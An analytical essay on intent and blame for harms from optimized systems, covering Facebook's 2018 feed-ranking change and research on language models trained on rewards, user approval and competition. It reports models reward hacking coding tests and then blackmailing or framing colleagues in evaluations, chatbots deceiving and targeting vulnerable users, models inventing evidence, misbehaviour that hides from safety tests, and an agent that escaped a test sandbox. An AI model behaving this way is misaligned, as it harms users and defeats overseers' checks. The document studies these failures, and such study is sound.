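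Testing the software cannot show whether engagement was a poor proxy for user benefit or a good proxy for revenue, because the code, training data and A/B test results could be identical in either case. The difference lies in what people at the company wanted and how they responded to bad news. Public mission statements are weak evidence, since a company has reasons to say it cares about its users whether or not it does. Even withdrawing a harmful feature is ambiguous, because bad publicity costs money and the company may have acted to avoid that loss.

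The diagnosis can also change over time. A team may sincerely believe that people spend more time in an app when it is good for them, discover that this is false, and leave the objective alone because revenue is rising. The harm first came from a poor proxy for users' benefit, but the company has now chosen to accept it for the sake of profit. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) presents case studies suggesting that current business practices make the failures of online metrics worse, which is a reason to expect this pattern.

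Observers may also blame a strange learned goal when a system was only doing its assigned task. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) discusses an AI agent that escaped a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in July 2026 and broke into another company's systems while looking for solutions to the test. DeBardeleben rejects the claim that the agent "went rogue", because the available evidence suggests it was still pursuing the objective people had given it. Those people had told it to attempt advanced attacks, and the barrier they relied on failed.

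### Whether permission changes what a model learns

Recent work on reward hacking mostly concerns language models that write code. Developers often reward such a model when its program passes tests, and the model may learn to cheat, for example by ending the program before the tests run. Learning to cheat can also change how the model behaves on unrelated tasks, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

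Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made incorrect, and gave it hints about how to cheat. Models that learned to cheat did so on nearly every problem by the end of training. They also did worse on tests of general misconduct, including opportunities to blackmail someone and to frame a colleague.

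The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction saying that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting, a technique called inoculation prompting. The models still learned to cheat, but their misconduct scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. The instruction changed what the models learned from cheating, even though the reward was the same.

Teaching the model the same idea beforehand did not work. Jose and Stastny first trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior, and the model then endorsed that view even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had received neither the documents nor the instruction. A model's ability to state a company's policy is therefore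 weak evidence that the policy will shape what it learns later.

Giving a model permission to cheat can also make it cheat less once the developer removes the instruction. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training instructions asked for such programs, the model cheated less afterwards under normal instructions. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated in almost every case while a sentence in the prompt encouraged it, and almost never after the researchers removed the sentence.

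But these results are fragile. Wichers and colleagues also tried to stop a model from learning to agree with users' wrong math answers. Telling it to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was. Anthropic notes that longer training sometimes weakens the effect, and Jose and Stastny cite a 2026 replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit. All these experiments used models much less capable than the strongest ones of late 2026, so the size of the effect may differ in current products.

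*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that permission given in training can hide a problem without removing it. The models behaved well on standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training instruction, sometimes even when the prompt meant the opposite. The effect was smaller but still present when the models trained on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning.

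Mixing bad training data with good data had a similar result. When insecure code made up 20% of the training examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but that rose to 22.3% when the researchers asked it to format its answers like code. A company whose model passes a standard safety test may therefore reasonably but wrongly believe that the model is safe.

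These experiments mean that someone investigating a harm cannot tell from the reward alone what a company taught its model. Two models can earn the same reward for the same shortcut and learn different things from it, depending on whether their instructions allowed the shortcut. The investigator would also need to see the training prompts. The same applies to chatbots trained on user approval.

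## Facebook's 2018 change to its news feed ranking

How a company responds to bad news is often the best evidence of what it intended when it chose what to optimize, but outsiders seldom see the response. Facebook is an exception because in 2021 lawyers for Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave a large set of internal documents to Congress and the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and journalists reported on them in detail. Many of the documents concern a change to the news feed in January 2018. Staff were criticizing the change before the end of that year.

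### Why Facebook changed the feed

Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together*. Facebook would show more posts from friends and family and more posts it expected to start conversations, which left less room for posts from publishers and businesses. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

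Facebook also had a business reason for the change. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and that people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. One data scientist later wrote that the teams never really worked out why activity had dropped.

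Both reasons may have been sincere. An employee combined them in an internal training video, saying, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." Less time on the site would not necessarily have reduced revenue. WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) quotes Zuckerberg as saying that time spent interacting with people was more profitable than time spent passively consuming content. According to Gizmodo, Haugen's lawyers later complained that Zuckerberg had misled investors by announcing that Facebook would put meaningful interactions ahead of engagement. Comments and reshares are forms of engagement, so the company had mostly replaced one engagement measure with another.

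### Points for each interaction

The new measure was called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* lists the weights that staff recorded in December 2017. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, a reply to an event invitation earned 15, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. Hagey and Horwitz report the same figures, except that they put a reply to an invitation at 5 points, or 30 if it was significant. A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens (words or pieces of words), so a hostile comment could earn as many points as a kind one.

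Two invented posts show the effect. Post A is pleasant and collects 100 likes. Post B starts an argument.

| Interaction | Points each | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 100 likes = 100 | 20 likes = 20 |
| Angry reactions | 5 | 0 | 10 reactions = 50 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 0 | 5 comments = 150 |
| Total | | 100 | 220 |

Post B gets more than twice the points from about a third as many interactions. Most of its score comes from the comments. If the angry reactions had earned no points, Post B would still have scored higher, 170 to 100.

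Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the people involved were. The multiplier was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. If all the activity on Post B came from strangers, its score would fall to 66, below that of a post with 100 likes from friends, which counted in full. But if both posts came from publishers and drew mostly strangers, both scores would shrink by the same proportion, and Post B would still rank higher, by 66 to 30. The multiplier helped friends' posts compete with public arguments, but it didn't stop publishers from competing with each other by starting arguments.

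Staff had a little over a month to choose the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes or comments than usual to predict how many more posts people would write as a result. So the weights partly reflected how well each kind of feedback kept people posting. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, then at the research organization Data & Society, told Metz that the research looked quite limited because the document included no mention of asking users about the content of posts or comments.

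### What staff found and what Facebook did

Before the launch, at least one employee asked on an internal message board whether giving reactions five times the weight of likes would fill the feed with controversy. The employee reasoned that a post about buying a coffee gets a few likes, while a provocative headline gets angry faces. Colleagues replied that it was possible and that the company was working to limit posts that goad people into responding. Facebook also ran three tests of the new measure at different strengths before launch, according to a spokeswoman.

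The first problem that led Facebook to change its strategy was a loss of users. In April 2018 the company found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook on Android phones each day. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it would balance MSI with more video.

In repeated surveys that summer, many users also said their feeds had got worse. In the fall Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, told Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while news videos and articles about animals did poorly. Peretti had an interest in the matter, because the change had reduced BuzzFeed's traffic. But in November a Facebook researcher checked the claim against company data and found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The pattern also appeared across 13 other popular publishers and sites.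 The researcher warned that some publishers would profit from it to their readers' detriment.

In April 2019 two researchers reported that political parties were making similar complaints. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had caused the negative share of its posts to rise from 50% to 80%. Parties in Spain said they were trapped in negative campaigning. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that runs attack ads has a reason to blame Facebook, but they describe the incentive predicted in the November memo.

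The same month, a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Others later focused on downstream MSI, a component that promoted a post if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. In early tests, false content spread less when Facebook reduced this component for political and health posts, and the company made that change in spring 2020.

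Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other kinds of content. In an April 2020 memo, she told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but had set a condition: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The proposal was meant to correct the effects of MSI, but it would be judged by its effect on MSI. A fix that worked by reducing hostile comments and reshares would tend to fail that test, because those interactions also earned points.

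Facebook had reasons besides engagement for rejecting fixes. *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes an internal post from August 2019 about a plan to prioritize high-quality news. According to the post, the company decided not to reduce low-quality news because it feared accusations of bias against conservatives. Facebook denied withholding feed changes because of their effect on any one party. Social Media Today's *Has Facebook made use more divided* quotes a report that the company's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, called efforts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic".

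Facebook reduced the ranking weight of the angry reaction in stages. By November 2019, researchers had found that angry reactions were more frequent on political misinformation and low-quality news than on other political posts. Facebook cut the weight from 5 to 1.5, and in September 2020 announced that it would drop to zero around October 1. An internal proposal from July 2020 shows that staff had consulted the communications department about whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". The company was therefore considering its reputation as well as misinformation.

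In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president who oversaw ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits.

### Facebook's reply

Nick Clegg, Facebook's vice president of global affairs, denied in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021) that the company, now called Meta, ignored inconvenient research. He argued that the drawbacks of some proposals outweigh their benefits, and that a few quotations from leaked documents can make a hard choice look as if it had one right answer. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, said partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

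Clegg is right that rejecting a proposal is different from ignoring research, and Facebook did act on some findings when it made the spring 2020 change. But in his reply, Clegg does not explain the decision on Stepanov's proposal or say what Facebook weighed against the spread of false content. In the memo, Stepanov mentions only the effect on MSI.

Facebook's public account also left out much of what staff had told the company. *Investments to Fight Polarization* (2020) presented the 2018 change as a measure against divisive content. Facebook published it in May 2020, more than a year after the researchers' report on political parties and about a month after Stepanov's memo.

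### How knowledge builds up while the objective stays

The AI Incident Database includes Hagey and Horwitz's article, but no single label for intent describes these events well. Facebook adjusted the formula several times but kept rewarding comments and reshares. A user might have seen the same kind of hostile post for the same reason in early 2018 and in mid-2020, though by 2020 the company knew more about the formula's effects.

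| Date | New information | Fault it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | An employee predicts that the weights will favor controversy | Negligence, if the tests before launch did not look for this |
| November 2018 | Company data link negative comments to more clicks | Recklessness, if people with power to change the ranking understood the risk and disregarded it |
| April 2019 | Parties in several countries report posting more attacks | Recklessness, with stronger evidence that the risk was serious |
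| April 2020 | Tests have shown that a specific change reduces false content, and the chief executive hears a proposal to extend it | Knowledge, if the chief executive was practically certain that harm would continue without the change |

The label "unintentional" fits the launch reasonably well but doesn't account for the decision of April 2020. "Intentional" would wrongly imply that the team that chose the weights in a hurry in 2017 already knew what Zuckerberg heard in 2020.

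The early warning is weaker evidence than it looks in hindsight, because in a company with thousands of engineers, someone has probably predicted almost every bad outcome, along with many that never happened. The question on a message board shows that the harm was foreseeable, but not that anyone who approved the launch expected it. The November 2018 memo is better evidence because it contains data, although it may not have reached anyone who could change the ranking. By April 2020 that uncertainty was gone, because the person who made the decision had received the briefing.

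The date also determines whether the question is if Facebook tested its new objective carefully enough before launch or why it left the objective in place afterwards. Keeping the objective becomes harder for the company to justify once staff have a tested alternative, because it can no longer say that it knew of nothing better. It can still say that the alternative's drawbacks were too great, but then it has to explain what they were.

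In the Indian case, Facebook found a loss of daily users in April 2018 and had a different strategy for 11 countries within about five months. After the November 2018 memo, the company took almost two years to reduce the weight of angry reactions to zero. Part of the difference is that a loss of users is easy to count, while staff had to argue about what an angry face meant. But the comparison shows that the company could revise the objective quickly when the damage appeared in a measure it already cared about.

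These documents can prove only so much about intent, because tort law treats practical certainty as intent only if it concerns the harm itself. Facebook's tests gave it good evidence that downstream MSI spread false content, but they did not show that any particular person would become ill, lose a friend or turn violent because of it. A claim about one of those harms would need separate evidence that ranking caused it and that the company knew it would.

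### What experiments show about ranking

The complaints from publishers and parties can't show what the ranking caused, because other things were changing at the same time. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with clashes over Catalan independence. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to different feeds.

In one experiment, Facebook staff moved some users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. Those users saw more posts and generated more advertising revenue, perhaps because they were scrolling further in search of something interesting. Yet in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe a 2018 presentation in which an employee wrote that usage drops immediately when the company turns ranking off. Ranking can therefore raise engagement without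 raising short-term revenue, which complicates the idea that one is simply a proxy for the other.

Outside researchers have mostly tested political effects on adults, and none of their experiments tested the 2018 change itself. The experiments also have little bearing on teenagers' mental health, which was the issue in the Los Angeles trial against Meta and YouTube.

The largest experiment on feed ranking took place on Meta's platforms around the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed for three months in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). The Facebook part of the study had more than 23,000 participants. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platform and saw less uncivil content, but they saw more political content and more content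 from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge and polarization did not change significantly. In a companion experiment, *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions* (2023), removing reshared posts reduced the amount of untrustworthy news people saw but did not significantly affect polarization.

These results support the staff's claim that reshares spread unreliable content, and they count against the claim that three months of ranking makes an individual user more polarized. They provide little evidence about the parties' complaint, because if a Polish party posts more attacks when the ranking rewards them, its campaign affects users in both groups. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) also pointed out in *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, But Do They?* that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation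 during the study, so the ranked feed in the comparison was not its usual one.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared what Twitter's ranking selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they showed about 800 users posts from their own ranked feed and from a chronological one. Of the political posts, 62% in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Users said the ranked posts made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer the political posts the ranking picked. This is direct evidence that engagement was a poor proxy for what users wanted from political content, but it does not show a lasting change in anyone's views. Ranking by stated preferences reduced the anger, but it may also have shown people more posts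 from their own side.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested whether hostile posts change attitudes by building a browser extension that reordered people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter). Their study, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, followed 1,256 users for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms, and the extension moved them up or down. Seeing more or fewer of these posts shifted people's feelings toward the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Together with Milli and colleagues' result, this makes it plausible that engagement ranking increases political hostility somewhat. But the researchers ranked posts by hostility, not engagement, and did not test how long the effect lasted.

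In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to its ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged and moved toward conservative positions on several issues, though their hostility to the other party did not change significantly. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after the ranking was turned off.

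This asymmetry matters for establishing a but-for cause. The 2020 experiment on Facebook removed the ranking for people who had already used it for years. If some of the ranking's effects persist in the accounts people follow, such a test will underestimate what the ranking originally caused.

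## Experiments that train language models on user approval and audience competition

The experiments on social media feeds compared rankings that platforms had already built, so they could not show how a product would have developed under a different objective. Researchers can test this with small language models by training a model to win approval and comparing it with the same model before training. They mostly use other language models as the audience, partly because training a manipulative chatbot on real people would be unethical.

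### Training on thumbs-up ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, makes a chatbot more likely to produce replies like those rated thumbs up and less likely to produce replies like those rated thumbs down. They repeatedly collected new conversations with the updated chatbot and trained it again until the ratings stopped improving.

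| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user strongly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage the user |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
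| Political questions | A question reveals the user's political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model rarely did harm in these settings, except for some cases in action advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful replies became common within a few rounds of training. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed similarly.

In these first runs, all the simulated users gave "gameable" feedback, meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. This is unrealistic for therapy talk, because many people would rather hear a difficult truth, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in that setting into two groups. Vulnerable users, whose backgrounds implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. The other users, whose backgrounds implied independence, gave higher ratings to sound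 advice. The result held even when the chatbot was not told that a user was gullible, because it could pick up other clues.

Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Suppose, for illustration, that vulnerable users approve of 90% of encouraging replies and 20% of cautious ones, while other users approve of 10% of encouraging replies and 90% of cautious ones. The chatbot then gets the most approval by encouraging vulnerable users and being cautious with everyone else.

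| Chatbot's behavior | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 10% = 11.6% |
| Cautions everyone | 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 90% = 88.6% |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 90% = 90.0% |

Targeting the vulnerable users gets the highest score, but only by 1.4 percentage points. A company that compared the last two chatbots in an A/B test would see a small improvement in user satisfaction. With a million users, the better-rated chatbot would encourage 20,000 people to harm themselves or others.

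### Why the usual safety checks failed

Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The manipulative chatbots often scored about the same as the original model, and the differences disappeared when only 2% of users during training had been vulnerable. General tests rarely include the clues that trigger the harmful behavior. Security researchers call such a hidden trigger a backdoor and usually worry that an attacker will plant one, but here ordinary training on ratings created it.

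Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when they made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the safety tests, so a harmful product looked safer.

The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in some settings, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in all of them. In conversations about therapy and politics, GPT-4o-mini removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from borderline conversations that passed. In booking assistance, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming to have made bookings and started discouraging people from traveling, for example by raising doubts about the weather. GPT-4o-mini was worse at recognizing this subtler manipulation.

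These experiments show that approval training can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't measure how often this happens in real products. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected harmful behavior and wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward it. They acknowledge that the feedback in the action-advice scenario was unrealistic, but argue that the risk remains if even a small minority of real users give such feedback. The 2% result supports this argument, provided that the chatbot can identify those users.

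The conversations were also only one or two turns long. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and did not noticeably increase the harm. The researchers expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, but they tested only models far less capable than those of late 2026.

### Competing for customers, votes and attention

A chatbot can also learn from winning a competition. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou trained each model on the winning messages. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments on both messages.

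El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on products, candidates and news stories not used in training. They used GPT-4o to check the messages for deception and other harms. The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9% of its contests against the original.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | Harm measured | Share of messages, before and after |
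|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% → 5.5% |

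Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the news report gave it as 78. But Llama gained engagement while producing less disinformation.

Some of the increases are large only in relative terms. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation is about 3 extra pitches out of 1,024. The paper's abstract pairs that rise with a 6.3% increase in sales, but the sales figure comes from the other training method. Its headline figures for elections combine results from different models.

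El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by demographics such as age and income. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in campaigns again rose on average, by 18% and 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior on social media fell slightly. The evidence that competition increases misrepresentation and populism is stronger than the evidence that it increases disinformation. El and Zou count populism as a harm because it oversimplifies issues and divides people, but not everyone would agree that it is one.

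Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the simulated result. This suggests that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't show that the false claims caused the improvement. Real customers can look up a product or return it, and El and Zou acknowledge that such reactions might discourage fabrication.

Later work found similar effects in other simulations. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The models were rewarded almost entirely for increasing a simulated juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. With a skeptical juror, invented evidence rose from about one claim per trial to more than six. Logical arguments also tended to persuade the juror, so the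 models could earn reward honestly, but the reward did not favor honest methods over dishonest ones. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that agents competing in a bidding game drifted toward deception, and *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception in simulated bargaining.

Wei and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem. Telling the models which tactics were unacceptable helped at first, but the effect wore off during training. Some models noted in their written reasoning that a tactic was forbidden and then used it anyway. Subtracting reward for each unacceptable tactic worked better and cut their number by more than half, but the models then gained much less persuasive power. A company that made this change would give up some of what it was training for, much as Facebook would have by extending its limits on reshares.

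### Does the model intend to manipulate?

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed definitions of intent that do not require an AI system to have feelings or consciousness. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had the action made no difference to that outcome.

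Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine this idea. Under their basic definition, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome:

value of the chosen action ≤ value of the alternative, with the outcome held fixed

The full definition covers agents with several reasons for acting, and it excludes side effects by counting only the smallest set of outcomes that satisfies this condition. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would not start the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

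The definitions can disagree about an engagement-optimized product. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that is rewarded when a user watches, even if the user has fallen asleep with the app running. They show that, although the recommender can't make anyone fall asleep, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending a specific outcome can imply that it intends only the viewing that happens while users sleep, because that is the best possible result. Under the newer definition, an agent can intend only outcomes it believes it can affect, so the recommender intends the viewing that its own choices produce.

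Suppose for now that the chatbot in therapy talk chooses its replies to get approval. With the invented approval rates above, it encourages a vulnerable user to take drugs because encouragement gets approval 90% of the time and caution only 20%. If caution were guaranteed to get as much approval, the chatbot would have no reason to prefer encouragement, so it intends to get approval. If the user were certain to take the drugs anyway, caution would still get approval only 20% of the time, and the chatbot would still prefer encouragement. The drug use is therefore a side effect, like the destruction of Alice's car.

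The answer is different in action advice, where users give higher ratings after they have tried the harmful activity. The chatbot intends the activity because it is a step toward approval. In booking assistance, the user's false belief that the booking succeeded is also a step toward approval. So whether the chatbot intends a harm depends on whether that harm helps it earn the reward. Tort law would sometimes reach a different result, because it also counts knowledge as intent.

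All of this assumes that the chatbot is seeking approval, which needs its own evidence. Such evidence could come from testing whether it acts differently when manipulation no longer earns approval. The 2% experiment suggests that it might, because the chatbot gave sound advice to users who would not have rewarded encouragement. But those users also had different backgrounds, so the chatbot could have simply learned to encourage people who seem gullible, without any goal of winning approval.

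A better test would separate the user's apparent gullibility from the reward for encouraging them. Researchers could give the trained chatbot a user who seems gullible but has said they will give any encouragement a thumbs down. If the chatbot switched to caution, that would be evidence that it was seeking approval. If it kept encouraging the user, it would more likely be following a learned habit. Ward and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the game agent that ran past the coin, and conclude that getting the coin was not, on its own, the agent's reason for running to the end of the level.

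Such tests are harder to interpret for language models, because changing a prompt can change more than one thing. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence also named the explosive, which may have caused the refusal. A naive reading of the test would miss this and conclude that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues note that their test works best for systems that reliably adapt their behavior to achieve a goal, and it is uncertain how well this describes language models.

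Williams and colleagues examined the written reasoning of a model trained with users of whom 10% were vulnerable. The model almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, and it often planned to deceive users, supposedly for their own good. This looks like intent, but the researchers drew no firm conclusion because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces its answer.

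Some false statements may not be deliberate. Wei and colleagues asked their models whether particular invented claims were true, and the models became worse at recognizing the inventions as training continued. But ignorance was not the whole explanation, because the models used about as many unacceptable tactics even after further training made them almost perfect at identifying invented claims.

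### What the training selected and what the developer wanted

The evidence that training selected for manipulation is much stronger than the evidence that the model intended it. The causal question is whether the behavior would have appeared if those users had not rewarded it. The original model rarely encouraged harmful behavior in therapy talk, while the trained one often did, and the change was concentrated among users who rewarded it. This suggests that the training objective caused the behavior, and the inference doesn't depend on any theory of the model's goals. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) similarly argues that design choices and reinforcement learning can produce manipulation even if the model does not intend it.

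Neither claim shows what the developer wanted. A developer who trains on thumbs-up ratings, as OpenAI did before its April 2025 update, may want only satisfied users. Intent is easier to establish when someone has written the goal down. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models hidden business instructions. In one case, an airline customer who was very short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When told to promote the voucher, it used the customer's financial difficulties as a reason to take the voucher.

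Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or financial problems to promote the hidden goal. GPT-6.1-sol, one of the newest models tested, promoted the goal in at most 2.1% of replies. So a business can intend to steer its customers and still fail because of how the developer trained the model. This is some evidence that newer models can resist a manipulative instruction, but it does not show that they would resist training that rewards manipulation.

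Jiang and colleagues tested whether customers' vulnerability affected the replies by changing one sentence at a time, for example from "Money is extremely tight for me right now" to "Money is not an issue for me right now." They compared how much the hidden goal changed the assistant's tactics in each case. This shows whether an assistant exploits a particular weakness, but someone who sees only the conversation can't easily tell whether a business asked it to promote the product. When the instructions told the assistant to hide its goal, detectors trained on openly stated goals did little better than chance, so an investigator would need to see the instructions.

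Even a developer who wanted no manipulation may deserve blame for it. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023), in *SHAPE*, report that most machine ethicists and policymakers seem to hold designers or deployers morally responsible for what an autonomous system does. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness separately from intent. They compare the chosen action with an alternative and reduce the blame if the alternative would have cost more:

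blameworthiness = (probability of harm − probability under the alternative) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and a smaller N gives more weight to cost. Suppose that training on user ratings gives a vulnerable user a 30% chance of harm, and training on paid experts' ratings would lower this to 10%. If the experts would cost 2 units more and N is 10, the developer's blameworthiness is (0.3 − 0.1) × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.16. If there are several alternatives, the developer's blameworthiness is the highest figure that any of them gives.

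The probabilities used to judge a developer can differ from the developer's own estimates. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who honestly believes a drug is safe because he never read the warning that came with it. They would judge him by the probability he should have assigned after reading it. A developer who trained a chatbot on user ratings after 2024 could have read Williams and colleagues' results, so an honest belief that approval training was harmless would be a weaker excuse than before.

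## The April 2025 GPT-4o update examined as an accident

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. A court would ask whether OpenAI should have known better, especially since researchers had already published experiments on this kind of training, while an accident investigator would ask how the update got through every check that could have stopped it. The methods for answering the investigator's question come from transport and heavy industry, and a death involving a self-driving test car shows how they work.

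### How investigators assigned cause in the Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's self-driving software was driving, and a safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash.

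| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down toward the center console. |
| 5.6 | The sensors detect Herzberg about 350 feet away. The software labels her a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" by turns, and discards her earlier positions each time the label changes. |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and Herzberg comes into the area that an attentive driver would normally scan. |
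| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent. It holds off braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do, in case of a false alarm. |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up. |
| 0.2 | The delay ends. The software does not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only when that could prevent a crash. |
| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer away. |

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also listed contributing factors. Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators poorly and done too little to keep them alert, and the board attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona had barely overseen the testing of automated cars.

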